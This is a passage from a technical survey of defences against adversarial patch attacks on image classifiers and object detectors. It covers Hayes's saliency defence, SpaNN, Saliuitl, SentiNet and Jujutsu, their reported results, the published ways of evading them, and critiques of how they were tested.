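Hayes tested the defence on 400 ImageNet photographs and the classifier VGG-19. The targeted attacks were meant to reach at least 90 percent confidence in the wrong label, while the untargeted ones stopped at the first wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that the defence repaired. For the last column, Hayes supplied the patch's location and filled the area in from its surroundings instead of blacking it out.

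| Patch area | Targeted LaVAN | Brown's toaster patch | Untargeted LaVAN | Untargeted LaVAN, location known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.0 | 95.9 | 63.0 | 99.0 |
| 5% | 93.4 | 76.1 | 40.3 | 93.5 |
| 10% | 67.2 | 53.8 | 30.1 | 88.0 |
| 25% | 15.3 | 9.0 | 13.6 | 68.5 |

The last column suggests that most failures occurred because the defence did not find the patch. When given the patch's location, it repaired 99 percent of the smallest untargeted attacks, compared with 63 percent when it had to search.

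Hayes explains that the defence needs a strong signal, which a weak attack doesn't provide. If only two labels are plausible, 90 percent confidence requires the wrong label to lead by about 2.2 in the model's raw scores. An untargeted attack can stop at a lead of 0.1. The patch then has to contribute much less, so fewer of the pixels around it exceed μ. An attacker who accepts any wrong label is therefore much more likely to evade the defence, even without knowing about it.

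Attack strength doesn't explain everything, though. When Hayes required 99 percent confidence instead of 90, the share of 2 percent LaVAN patches that the defence repaired fell slightly, from 98.0 to 93.5 percent. These figures come from different sets of photographs, because the stricter attack succeeded on fewer images. Attack strength also doesn't explain why large patches are so hard to find. Perhaps a large patch can spread its influence over more pixels, leaving fewer above the threshold, but Hayes didn't test this.

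The defence also made the classifier wrong on 12 percent of clean images. VGG-19's accuracy fell from 74.2 to 65.4 percent, about the same as the smaller VGG-11. If one photograph in 1,000 carried a patch, the defence would lose about 88 correct answers on the clean photographs and prevent at most one error.

### Scattering the same pixels

Hayes also showed how to get past the defence. Simply running the attack against the defended classifier doesn't work, because the defence blacks out the patch as soon as its cluster exceeds φ. The optimiser then gets no more information about those pixels. In Hayes's experiments, the defence often blacked out the patch well before the classifier gave the target label.

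The successful attack keeps the altered pixels apart. The attacker picks pixels at random within a larger area, thins out any clumps, and runs LaVAN on the remaining pixels. The attacker doesn't know the defence's thresholds and estimates them by trial and error. In each row of the table below, the attacker alters 2 percent of the image's pixels. The spacing is the average distance between neighbouring altered pixels if they are spread evenly.

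| Area containing the altered pixels | Spacing in pixels | Attack success without defence (%) | Repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the image | 1.0 | 71.1 | 98.0 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 70.8 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 72.3 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 74.1 | 29.9 |
| Whole image | 7.1 | 80.5 | 4.6 |

Scattering the pixels cost the attacker nothing. The attack even worked better on the undefended classifier when the pixels could be anywhere.

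Pixels scattered over a whole photograph are not a patch, because a printed sticker hides whatever is behind it and can't leave the original scene visible between its dots. Hayes argues that the scattered attack is still realistic because someone who uploads a file to an online classifier controls every pixel of it. That is true, but such a person doesn't need a patch and could use the older kind of attack that changes every pixel slightly.

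The result also has little bearing on patches that cover a quarter of the image. The defence repairs 29.9 percent of images when the attacker scatters alterations inside that area, but only 15.3 percent when an ordinary LaVAN patch fills it. At 10 percent of the image, a solid patch is again slightly harder to repair than a scattered one. Scattering therefore helps an attacker who is limited by the number of pixels they can change rather than by the area of the patch.

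The scattered attack may leave its own trace. Hayes noticed that the influential parts of nearly all ordinary ImageNet photographs form thin but continuous regions on the saliency map, while the scattered attack produces sparse noise.

### A compact patch that gets through

Chiang and colleagues broke the defence in 2020 with solid square patches, without scattering anything. They attacked VGG-19 under the same rules as in their test of local gradient smoothing. The table gives the defended classifier's accuracy in percent.

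| Attack | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the defence | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| Accounts for the defence | 13 | 8 | 5 |

They used BPDA with the do-nothing stand-in, which removes the obstacle Hayes described. The optimiser receives a derivative even for pixels the defence has blacked out, so it can keep changing the patch until a version survives the defence. This stand-in is generally a poor choice against defences that blank out a region, but it was enough here, and a better attack could only lower the figures further.

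Chiang and colleagues report accuracy but not where the masks fell, so it is unclear how the patches survived. Their influence may have stayed below the threshold, as it does for many untargeted patches that weren't designed to evade the defence, or they may have shifted the mask onto the main object, so that the defence blacked out the evidence for the correct label.

The second way is plausible because this defence always removes something. The mask tends to cover the patch if there is one, but otherwise covers part of the object in the photograph. On CIFAR-10, the defended classifiers were right 45.3 percent of the time on clean images but 59.3 percent of the time under a 5×5 patch from an attack that ignored the defence. An attack that took the defence into account lowered accuracy to 15.6 percent. With 2×2 patches, such an attack left the defended classifiers at 20.2 percent, below the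 25.4 percent of undefended ones.

The defence was also very sensitive to its settings, and Hayes gives no method for choosing them. Chiang and colleagues had to adjust them by trial and error, and the settings that helped most against patches did the most damage on clean images.

### SpaNN: from one threshold to twenty

SpaNN does not rely on a single saliency threshold. Byrd Victorica and colleagues observed that clean and attacked images change differently as the threshold rises, and they trained a small neural network to recognise the difference. SpaNN detects attacks but does not clean the image.

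It starts from the output of the model's first convolutional layer. This layer has many channels, each of which responds to a different small pattern, and SpaNN adds them up into one grid of numbers, M. For each of twenty thresholds β, from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, it marks the cells that satisfy

M(i, j) ≥ β · max(M)

Byrd Victorica and colleagues call the marked cells important neurons and β a saliency threshold. But M shows how strongly an early layer responds to each part of the image, whereas the saliency map in Hayes's defence shows how much each part affects the answer. First layers respond mostly to edges and colour contrasts, so SpaNN's measurement is probably closer to the image gradient than to influence on the output. SpaNN has the advantage of needing no derivatives, and it can also catch a patch that has failed to change the model's answer.

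At each threshold, SpaNN groups the marked cells with DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm that finds dense groups of any shape and doesn't need to know in advance how many there are. SpaNN links cells only if they are at most 1 apart. A cell can therefore connect to the ones above, below, left and right of it, but not to its diagonal neighbours. Groups with fewer than four cells don't count as clusters. SpaNN then records four numbers:

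- how many cells are marked
- how many clusters there are
- the average distance between cells in the same cluster, averaged over all clusters
- how much that distance varies from cluster to cluster, as a standard deviation

With twenty thresholds, each of the four curves has twenty points. SpaNN rescales each curve to run between −1 and 1, which keeps its shape but not its height. A network with two small convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones takes the rescaled curves as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

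A made-up example shows why the shapes differ. A grid has 10,000 cells with values spread evenly between 0 and 6. An attacker covers 400 of them with a patch that raises each value to 10.

| Threshold β | Marked cells, clean image | Marked cells, with patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 7,000 | 5,200 |
| 0.6 | 4,000 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 400 |

The patch raises the maximum, so the rest of the scene drops out at lower thresholds and the curve then stays at 400. Two patches of 200 cells each would produce the same counts. In real images from all four datasets that Byrd Victorica and colleagues examined, the count also usually falls at lower thresholds when there is a patch.

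### Results with one patch and several

Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained a separate version of SpaNN for each dataset, using only images with single patches. For the tests on object detectors, they trained it on one patch and tested it on another, a naturalistic patch that resembles a princess. For classifiers, they optimised a new patch for each image. The table gives the percentage of images that SpaNN sorted correctly into clean and attacked. The first figure in each cell is for patches that changed the model's output, and the second is for patches that did not.

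| Dataset | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA (people) | 90.2 / 92.1 | 95.1 / 95.8 | not tested |
| Pascal VOC | 86.1 / 84.8 | 91.2 / 89.0 | not tested |
| ImageNet | 96.7 / 96.4 | 96.6 / 96.6 | 97.3 / 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8 / 98.5 | 98.8 / 98.9 | 99.8 / 99.8 |

SpaNN did at least as well with several patches as with one, and better on three of the datasets. This matters because splitting a patch can make it stronger. On ImageNet, with the total patch area held constant, attacks succeeded 89.6 percent of the time with one patch, 94.3 percent with two and 98.5 percent with four.

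These accuracies are somewhat overstated because they come from the best alarm setting for each test, which a defender would have to choose beforehand. In the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests, the clean images were also limited to those the classifier had labelled correctly, which may be easier to recognise as clean. The INRIA results come from few images. The princess patch changed the output on only about 66 of 288 photographs, so the 90.2 percent accuracy comes from roughly 130 images, half of them clean.

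SpaNN also works fairly well without being trained on any attacks. When Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained it on curves from clean images and on random noise labelled as adversarial, its accuracy for single patches on ImageNet fell only from 96.6 to 93.8 percent, counting both successful and failed attacks. This is good evidence that the curves of clean images have a recognisable shape. On Pascal VOC, accuracy was much lower, at 84.2 percent for a conventional patch and 71.7 percent for the princess patch.

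*Saliuitl* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025), by the same team, extends SpaNN to repair the image as well. It starts from the highest threshold and works down, filling in the marked clusters and checking whether the model's output changes. On ImageNet this restored the correct label in 88.7 percent of successful attacks with one patch and 84.4 percent with four, but only 50.7 percent with a triangular patch. The team suspects that the square filters in convolutional networks respond less clearly to triangles. But they cut the triangles out of square patches without optimising them again, and only 8.9 percent of these attacks fooled the undefended model, so it is hard to tell how well Saliuitl would handle a patch optimised as a triangle.

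Other defences handle several patches without clustering. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) reports 46.3 percent robust accuracy on ImageNet under four patches that each cover 1 percent of the image.

### What the clustering costs and what it adds

SpaNN runs its clustering once for each threshold, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of thresholds. The number of patches doesn't affect the running time. Clean images take slightly longer than attacked ones because their activity is more even, which leaves more cells to cluster. This is a drawback in deployment, where nearly all images are clean.

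Using fewer thresholds saves time but modestly reduces accuracy. On ImageNet with one patch, overall accuracy was 93.4 percent with 4 thresholds, 95.8 with 10, 96.6 with 20 and 96.9 with 50. On Pascal VOC it rose to 95.7 percent with 20 thresholds but fell to 92.7 with 50, perhaps because the small network overfitted. Byrd Victorica and colleagues recommend 10 as a compromise.

The clustering may not be worth including. The supplement to *Saliuitl* describes a simpler version of the detection step that keeps only the first of the four curves, the number of marked cells. With one patch on ImageNet, the full method repaired 88.7 percent of successful attacks and spoiled 0.7 percent of clean predictions, compared with 88.1 percent and 1.3 percent for the simpler version. With four patches, the simpler version repaired slightly more than the full one. It did worse in some other tests, such as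 two patches on INRIA, where it repaired 35.5 percent and the full method repaired 38.7 percent.

A count of marked cells is the same whether they sit in one block or are scattered over the image. If the count alone does nearly as well, most of the signal seems to come from how strongly the patch activates the first layer compared with everything else, and little from the dense cluster that gave Hayes the idea. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the count, though, because the repair step in both versions still used clusters to locate the patch.

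SpaNN's main practical drawback is that it needs retraining for each new setting. The curves look similar across datasets, but their exact shapes depend on the images and especially on the model. Retraining takes few resources by the standards of neural networks, and for INRIA it required only 123 photographs and an attacked copy of each.

### Adaptive tests of SpaNN

For the adaptive attack, Byrd Victorica and colleagues added SpaNN's score to the attacker's loss:

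minimise (1 − γ) · attack loss + γ · SpaNN's score

A larger γ gives more weight to staying undetected. They trained five patches at each of seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95, all single patches meant to hide people from the object detector YOLOv2 on INRIA. As γ rose, SpaNN detected fewer patches, but the attack's success rate fell faster. They concluded that evading SpaNN makes a patch much weaker. *Saliuitl* repeats the experiment with the same seven values and reaches the same conclusion. The formula printed in *Saliuitl* would reward the attacker for being detected, which is presumably a sign error.

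The conclusion may be right, but the test leaves another explanation open. SpaNN's score depends on yes-or-no thresholds and DBSCAN clusters, which have no useful derivatives, and neither paper explains how the attack computed derivatives through them. If the optimiser got little or no guidance from the second term, raising γ may have only weakened the attack. A half-optimised patch fools the model less often and may also stand out less, so the results would look much the same as if the trace were hard to remove.

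A more convincing test would replace the thresholds with a smooth approximation. The number of marked cells at threshold β is roughly

n(β) ≈ Σ σ( (M(i, j) − β · max(M)) / τ )

where σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and τ sets how gradually it rises. This has a derivative everywhere except where two cells tie for the maximum, so an attacker could push the whole curve towards that of a clean image. In the made-up example above, the patch would only have to keep its values at or below 6, like the rest of the scene. Whether a patch that quiet in the first layer can still fool the model is an open question.

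The published tests also leave out the cases that favour the attacker. They include no adaptive attack on a classifier and no adaptive attack that uses several patches, although splitting a patch made ordinary attacks on ImageNet stronger. The tested patches also had to work on many images. A patch optimised for one known photograph would have more freedom to imitate that photograph's curves.

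## Transplant tests: SentiNet and Jujutsu

Digital watermarking blacks out the most influential region of an image whether or not it contains a patch, so it damages many clean images. A transplant test first pastes that region onto other images and checks whether the classifier gives them the same label.

Two detectors are built on this test. Chou and colleagues released SentiNet in 2018, and Chen and colleagues released Jujutsu in 2021 and published it in 2023. In their developers' tests, both detectors caught more than 95 percent of successful attacks with universal patches and wrongly flagged 3 to 5 percent of clean images. In later tests, both often missed patches made for a single image.

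### The same answer on other images

A Chihuahua can look much like an adversarial patch on a saliency map, but pasting each into another image can often tell them apart. A universal patch in the corner of a harbour scene usually stops the model from recognising the ship, while a small picture of a dog seldom does.

If R is the region and y is the label the model gave the original image, the test estimates

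T(R) = share of clean images z for which F(z with R pasted in) = y

where F(z) is the model's label for z. For a targeted universal patch, T(R) is close to the attack success rate that the attacker was trying to raise. That makes it a better trace than roughness or entropy, which an attacker may be able to reduce while keeping the patch effective. Lowering T(R) means that the patch fails on more images. The attacker's other option is to keep the defender from finding the region in the first place.

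The test also works for regions with ordinary pixels. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model during training, so that a chosen mark, such as a yellow flower, triggers a chosen label. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) uses the same reasoning to find such marks, copying part of an image onto several clean ones and checking whether all the labels agree. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) applies the test to unlabeled training images by counting how many of the altered images move to the suspicious image's cluster.

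Size complicates the test because a large enough piece of any photograph will transfer its label to another one simply by covering what was there. SentiNet measures this effect with a control, while Jujutsu limits it by cutting out a box of fixed size and pasting it where it covers little of importance.

### How SentiNet finds the region

SentiNet locates the region with Grad-CAM, which weights each of a network's late feature maps by its average derivative and then adds them up. Suppose that, for the label "toaster", one feature map has a weight of 0.5 and another −0.2. A grid cell over the patch, where the maps have values 8 and 1, scores 0.5 × 8 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. A cell over a dog, with values 0.5 and 4, scores −0.55, which the ReLU step sets to zero. A cell over a teapot, with values 2 and 1, scores 0.8.

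Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that leaving out the ReLU step made the maps worse at locating objects. For the VGG networks used in many patch tests, the map is a grid of only 14×14 cells, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide in a 224×224 image. A 50×50 patch touches four or five cells in each direction, and the outline of the region can't follow the patch exactly.

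SentiNet turns the map into a mask by keeping every cell that scores at least 15 percent of the maximum. In the example the cut-off is 0.57, so the mask includes the teapot as well as the patch. Selvaraju and colleagues had used the same threshold to draw boxes around ordinary objects. With VGG-16, the label or the box was wrong for 56.5 percent of images, and the label alone was wrong for 30.4 percent. The box was therefore wrong for more than a third of the images with correct labels.

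To separate the patch from the teapot, SentiNet looks for other labels that the image might support:

1. Selective search, a standard algorithm that groups pixels by their patterns and edges, divides the image into many candidate segments.
2. The model classifies each segment separately. SentiNet keeps the two most confident labels other than the original one, because an ImageNet photograph contains about 1.5 labelled kinds of object on average.
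3. SentiNet computes a Grad-CAM mask for each of these labels and subtracts it from the mask for the original label.

If one of the two labels is "teapot", its mask covers the teapot, and subtracting that mask leaves the patch. In Chou and colleagues' example, the first mask for a face recognition network covered both the attacker's mark and the face, and subtraction removed the face. SentiNet also keeps the original mask as a candidate, in case the subtraction removes part of the patch.

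The subtraction works only if the maps for different labels differ. Selvaraju and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation, the method Hayes used, gives almost the same map for "cat" and "dog" when both animals are in the picture, so subtracting one map from the other would leave very little.

### Two measurements and a fitted curve

SentiNet pastes each candidate region onto 100 clean images and counts how many the model gives the original image's label. It then fills the same shape with an inert pattern, normally random noise, pastes it onto the same images and averages the model's confidence in its predictions. If the confidence stays high, the shape is too small or too badly placed to hide much of the scene.

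The table uses made-up numbers to show why SentiNet needs both measurements.

| Region | Images fooled, of 100 | Average confidence under noise |
|---|---|---|
| Patch covering a tenth of the image | 95 | 85% |
| Ear of a dog | 1 | 88% |
| Dog filling most of the image | 70 | 20% |

The large dog fools the model on many images, and noise of the same shape leaves the model with low confidence, so the dog probably works by covering the rest of the image. The patch fools the model on even more images, but noise in its place does little, so the patch's effect must come from its content.

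The control has a small flaw because it averages the model's confidence in its predicted label, even when that label is wrong. If noise makes the model predict the wrong label with high confidence, SentiNet treats the scene as undisturbed.

Chou and colleagues wanted SentiNet to recognise attacks nobody had seen before, so they used only clean images to set its decision boundary. They plotted the two measurements for each clean image, divided the points into intervals along one axis, took the highest point in each interval and fitted a curve to these highest points. Some clean points still lie outside the curve, and their average distance from it is the tolerance. SentiNet flags an image whose point lies farther outside the curve than that. A defender who had examples of attacks could instead train a classifier on the two measurements, and Chou and colleagues observed that a simple parabola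 would separate attacked images from clean ones.

The defender can't directly choose a false positive rate with this procedure. Unless all the clean outliers are equally far from the curve, some are farther than average, so the rule flags a few of the images used to fit it.

### SentiNet's results

Chou and colleagues placed Brown's toaster patch at random positions on 400 ImageNet photographs, covering about 25 percent of each. The patch fooled the VGG-16 classifier on 338 of them, and SentiNet detected 333 of these attacks, a recall of 98.5 percent. The false positive rate was 4.8 percent. When they put two patches in each image, SentiNet missed at most three of 369 successful attacks, and its masks covered both patches 97.4 percent of the time. SentiNet also detected a printed patch in most frames of a video.

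A patch covering a quarter of the image is much larger than the 2 percent used in many other tests, and smaller patches are harder to cut out of a coarse map. Chen and colleagues measured a recall of only 73 percent for SentiNet with patches covering 5 to 7 percent of the image.

The backdoor results also suggest that the map's coarseness matters. SentiNet detected 365 of 368 successful attacks on a face recognition network with a 16×16 grid. On a road sign detector with a 12×12 grid, it detected 114 of 134 attacks, or 85 percent, and wrongly flagged 13 percent of clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute the difference to the coarser grid, whose masks include unrelated parts of the sign. The two tests also differed in the model, the images and the mark, so the grid may not be the only reason.

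SentiNet adds about 2.5 seconds per image, which Chou and colleagues consider acceptable for face recognition but possibly too slow for self-driving cars. Selective search takes 1.9 seconds of this and Grad-CAM takes 0.4. The total assumes that running the model on the pasted images takes 0.1 seconds, as they expect from efficient software, but this step took 2.5 seconds in their own software. Neural networks can segment an image in as little as 0.02 seconds, but Chou and colleagues kept selective search because an attacker could manipulate a network's output.

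### Jujutsu: a smoother map and a fixed box

Jujutsu finds one suspicious box, pastes it onto two images and compares labels. It doesn't use SentiNet's selective search, mask subtraction or fitted curve.

It uses SmoothGrad instead of Grad-CAM. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that maps of plain derivatives look speckled because the derivative changes sharply between images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps of several noisy copies:

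M̂ⱼ(x) = (1/n) Σ Mⱼ(x + noise)

Each copy gets new Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and n is the number of copies.

For a single pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1, suppose the model's score is 2x + 0.1 sin(100x). The sine term adds only a small ripple to the score, which rises by about 2 as the pixel goes from black to white. But the derivative, 2 + 10 cos(100x), swings between −8 and 12. If the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1, it spreads the copies over several ripples, and their average derivative is close to 2. With 50 copies the remaining random error is about 1, and halving it would take 200 copies. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the brightness range worked well and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

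Jujutsu processes the map as follows:

1. Replace each value in the map with the average over the surrounding 51×51 pixels.
2. Find the highest value and centre a box of 102×102 pixels on it, which covers about 20 percent of a 224×224 image.
3. Pick two images at random from a set of 1,000 that the attacker hasn't seen.
4. Find the least salient area of each and paste the contents of the box there.
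5. Flag the original image if both altered images get the same label as the original.

The averaging reduces the effect of stray pixels. A pixel with 100 times the saliency of its neighbours adds only 100/2,601, or about 0.04 times their typical value, to the average of its window. A patch that fills the window keeps its full value. Without this step, Jujutsu's recall against patches covering 10 percent of the image fell from 98.4 to 91.9 percent, because the box more often landed on a natural feature.

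The box is larger than the patch to allow for errors in locating it. A patch covering 5 percent of the image is 50 pixels wide, so it fits inside the box as long as the peak is within 26 pixels of the patch's centre both horizontally and vertically.

Jujutsu pastes the suspect region onto the least salient area of a held-out image, instead of using an inert pattern as SentiNet does. This leaves most of the evidence for the image's own label in place, so a region that changes the label has probably outweighed that evidence. In one test on ImageNet, pasting at random positions instead raised the false positive rate from 1.6 to 2.9 percent.

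### One attacked image and two clean ones

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a drumstick carries a patch that makes the model label it "toaster". The averaged saliency map peaks on the patch, so the box contains the patch. Jujutsu pastes the box into an unimportant area of two other photographs. If the model labels both of them "toaster", all three labels match and Jujutsu flags the drumstick photograph.

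A clean photograph of a sloth bear goes through the same steps. The model labels it "sloth bear", and the box covers the part of the animal that most influences this label. Jujutsu pastes the contents of the box into the least salient area of another photograph. The main object there stays visible, so the model keeps its original label for that photograph. This label differs from "sloth bear", so Jujutsu treats the bear photograph as clean. If Jujutsu pasted over the main object instead, the model would label the second photograph "sloth bear" too, which would cause a false alarm.

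This doesn't always work. In another clean photograph, the box contained a Chihuahua. When Jujutsu pasted it beside a dowitcher, a wading bird, the model classified the image as "Chihuahua" although the bird was still visible. If an object is small enough to fit inside the box, all the evidence for its label is pasted too, so it can change the model's prediction as a patch would.

Jujutsu repairs the suspicious region and cancels such an alarm if the label stays the same. This check lowered the average false positive rate across all datasets from 3.3 to 0.7 percent, with almost no loss of recall.

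### Recall and false alarms

Chen and colleagues tested patches covering 5, 6 and 7 percent of the image on four datasets, which were ImageNet, ImageNette (a ten-label subset of ImageNet), CelebA (celebrity portraits) and Places365 (scenes). Across all twelve combinations of patch size and dataset, recall averaged 95.9 percent and the false positive rate averaged 3.3 percent. The table gives the results, in percent, before the extra check.

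| Dataset | Recall, 5% patch | Recall, 6% patch | Recall, 7% patch | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 93.4 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 3.8–4.2 |
| ImageNette | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 | 8.1–9.2 |
| CelebA | 69.1 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 0 |
| Places365 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 0.5–0.6 |

CelebA produced no false alarms because the box usually holds only part of a face, which is too little for the model to recognise the same person in another portrait. But in ImageNet and ImageNette, the box can hold an entire small bird.

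ImageNette has only ten labels, which probably adds to Jujutsu's false alarms. Jujutsu picks the held-out images at random, so about one in ten already has the same label as the image under test. For those images, the labels match even if the pasted region has no effect.

Recall was low for small patches on CelebA because those patches fooled the model on only 83.2 percent of images. If each held-out image is an independent trial, such a patch should fool two of them 69.3 percent of the time (0.832²), which almost exactly matches the observed recall. For the other eleven combinations, recall equaled or exceeded the value this calculation predicts. The test therefore misses weak patches even if it locates them perfectly.

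This helps the attacker more than the word "weak" suggests. If a patch fools a share q of images, the share that it fools without an alarm is roughly

q(1 − q²)

This is close to zero for a patch that nearly always works, and peaks at about 38 percent when q is 0.58. In the CelebA test, patches covering 7 percent of the image fooled the model and escaped detection on about 1 percent of images. The 5 percent patches did so on 26 percent, although they were less effective. Chen and colleagues left out smaller patches because they didn't work universally. For example, a 4 percent patch on CelebA had a success rate more than 45 percent lower. Jujutsu may handle patches like these worst.

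The number of held-out images controls this trade-off. The next table compares Chen and colleagues' ImageNet results, which include the extra check, with the results expected if the trials were independent. All figures are percentages.

| Held-out images | Recall | Recall if independent | False positive rate | False positive rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | | 4.78 | |
| 2 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 1.76 | 0.23 |
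| 3 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

As held-out images are added, recall falls exactly as it would if each paste had the same small chance of failing. False positives fall much more slowly. Nearly half of the clean images flagged with two held-out images are also flagged with three, so the false positives must come mainly from a few clean images whose region changes the prediction on almost any image it is pasted onto. Using more than three held-out images would catch fewer patches without removing these false positives.

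A defender could also flag an image when either of the two labels agrees. This rule would flag a patch that fools 83 percent of images about 97 percent of the time. False positives on ImageNet would rise from 1.8 to about 7.8 percent, but the looser rule would probably be better on CelebA, where Jujutsu had no false positives.

SentiNet has an advantage here because it counts results over 100 images. A patch that fools the classifier on half of them still stands out if ordinary regions rarely fool it on more than a few. *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reran SentiNet with small toaster patches in the bottom right corner. The attack worked on only 28 percent of images, but SentiNet detected 88 percent of the successful attacks.

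Jujutsu is faster than SentiNet, at about 346 milliseconds per image. Computing the saliency map with SmoothGrad takes 340 of those milliseconds, even with only 15 noisy copies of the image. The undefended model takes less than 6 milliseconds.

### Patches made for one image

Both detectors need the patch to work on images other than the one it came from, and Chou and colleagues say that patches made for specific images could be a problem.

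Li and colleagues tested this by varying the number of images they used to optimise each patch. For medium-sized patches in the bottom right corner, SentiNet's recall was 100 percent with sixteen images, 99 percent with four and 81 percent with one. For the largest patches, it was 99.8, 97 and 57 percent. Recall stayed fairly high even with one image, perhaps because a strong patch can work on other images by accident.

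They also made glasses that caused a face recognition network to identify the wearer as a particular actor. Each pair worked for only one person. SentiNet flagged 0.72 percent of 978 successful attacks, less than its 2 percent false positive rate on clean faces. The glasses almost never fooled the network when transplanted onto other portraits, so the transplant test had little to detect.

Jujutsu has the same weakness. Dutta and Zhang found in 2025 that Brown's universal patch never succeeded against it, while three less visible attacks that fit the patch to each image succeeded 94 to 99.8 percent of the time. LaVAN succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time, although Dutta and Zhang describe it as image-specific too. As with Li and colleagues' one-image patches, a conspicuous patch with no limit on its pixel values may work on other images without being designed to.

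### Untargeted attacks, very large patches and several pieces

An untargeted patch can cause a different wrong answer on each image. For example, it might turn one breed of dog into another and a lorry into a bus. The labels then disagree after the transplant, as they do for a clean region. SentiNet has this problem too, because it counts only the images that get the original image's label.

Chen and colleagues tried to handle untargeted attacks by skipping the transplant and repairing the suspicious box in every image. They located the patch in more than 68 percent of attacked images, but the false positive rate rose to 44 percent.

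Very large patches cause a different problem for SentiNet. A larger patch means a larger area of noise in the control, and the model's average confidence falls. Chou and colleagues found that patches covering more than about 35 percent of the image could drop below the detection curve when made partly transparent, while still fooling the model 90 percent of the time. At that size, even a picture of a real toaster can make the model label the whole image a toaster, so it is hard to say what counts as an attack.

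Jujutsu is limited by the size of its box. Chen and colleagues tested digital patches covering up to 10 percent of the image, and recall was still about 99 percent at the larger sizes. But a patch covering 25 percent, as in SentiNet's main test, is 112 pixels wide and doesn't fit in the 102-pixel box. The defender can enlarge the box, but then more ordinary objects fit inside it too. With the extra check, a box covering 30 percent of the image raised recall from 97.7 to 99.1 percent and the false positive rate from 1.7 to 7.8 percent.

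Using a single box also assumes that the patch is in one piece and that its shape is roughly known. Chen and colleagues detected long rectangular patches with 97 percent recall by using a rectangular box, but they had to know the shape beforehand. For images with two or three patches, they repeated the detection and repair until the remaining regions passed the test, which also gave a recall of about 96 to 97 percent. This works if a single piece can fool the model, but if the pieces only work together, transplanting one would reveal nothing. SentiNet could do better in that case because its mask can cover several separate regions, which are then transplanted together, but its two-patch test used patches that each work alone.

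## Can a patch hide from a saliency map?

SentiNet and Jujutsu can only transplant a patch that their saliency maps have found, so they never test a patch that the maps miss. The developers of both detectors tried to make such patches, but these rarely fooled the model. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) had much more success. On four networks, their patches accounted for less than a tenth of the heat on a Grad-CAM map and still produced the attacker's label on 78 to 95 percent of images.

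### Why hiding should weaken a patch

The defenders argue that a patch can fool a model only by influencing its output, and that a saliency map shows which regions have that influence. A patch that the map doesn't highlight should therefore be too weak to work. This argument seems most convincing for universal patches, which have to outweigh whatever else is in the scene. Chou and colleagues conclude that an attacker can evade SentiNet only by lowering a patch's saliency until it fails on most images.

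The argument assumes that the map measures influence. But Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad both use derivatives, which measure how much the output would change if the picture changed slightly, and removing a patch is a larger change than that.

### Shrinking the heat in SentiNet

Chou and colleagues first checked whether an attacker can control a Grad-CAM map. By changing pixels all over an image, they reproduced the heatmap of a patch that wasn't there. When they confined the changes to the top left corner and aimed for heat in the bottom right, the heat appeared near the changed pixels instead. They concluded that a patch can't move the heat away from itself, but they showed only one example.

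Next they took a working patch and added noise to reduce its heat in the saliency map. The heat disappeared, but the patch fooled the model less and less often. This is weak evidence of a trade-off between hiding the patch and keeping it effective, because the loss used to optimize the noise had no term for fooling the model.

Their main test pursued both aims at once:

minimise w · (misclassification loss) + (1 − w) · (Grad-CAM heat)

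For each value of w they tried between 0 and 1, they made 40 universal patches and pasted each onto 100 ImageNet photographs. They counted a patch as hidden if less than half of it overlapped the Grad-CAM region. At the best value of w, about 10 percent of the attacks both fooled the model and stayed hidden.

The loss may have been poorly suited to the task. SentiNet's cut-off is 15 percent of the maximum, so only relative heat matters. Suppose the patch scores 10 and the rest of the scene scores 1. The cut-off is 1.5, so the mask contains only the patch. If the attacker reduces all the heat tenfold, the cut-off also falls tenfold and the mask stays the same. A loss that measures raw heat, as Chou and colleagues' description suggests theirs did, rewards this useless change. It doesn't specifically reward moving heat from the patch to the background, which would change the mask.

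An attacker could also target the step in which SentiNet looks for other labels in the image and subtracts their masks. Chou and colleagues considered two such attacks. In the first, part of the patch resembles a second label, so SentiNet subtracts that part and transplants an incomplete patch. In the second, the patch makes the segmentation algorithm split the scene into tiny pieces, so SentiNet finds no useful second label and transplants too large a region. They argued that both attacks were probably infeasible but tested neither, and they invited other researchers to try the first.

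That first attack is worth testing, because something similar seems to happen even with patches that weren't designed to cause it. Chen and colleagues attribute SentiNet's low recall in their comparison to patches that lay where the maps of several labels overlapped, so that the subtraction removed them.

### Jujutsu's saliency penalty

Chen and colleagues added a penalty on saliency to the usual objective for a universal patch:

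maximise E[ log Pr(target | x′) − β ‖M̂ₚ‖² ]

Here M̂ₚ is the part of the SmoothGrad map inside the patch, and ‖M̂ₚ‖² is the sum of its squared values. A larger β puts more weight on hiding the patch.

The penalty is hard to optimise because the map already consists of derivatives, so the attacker needs derivatives of derivatives. A network with ReLU units is made of flat pieces joined at kinks. Within each piece the slope is constant, so its own derivative is zero and the optimiser learns nothing about how to change the map. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus when working backwards through the network:

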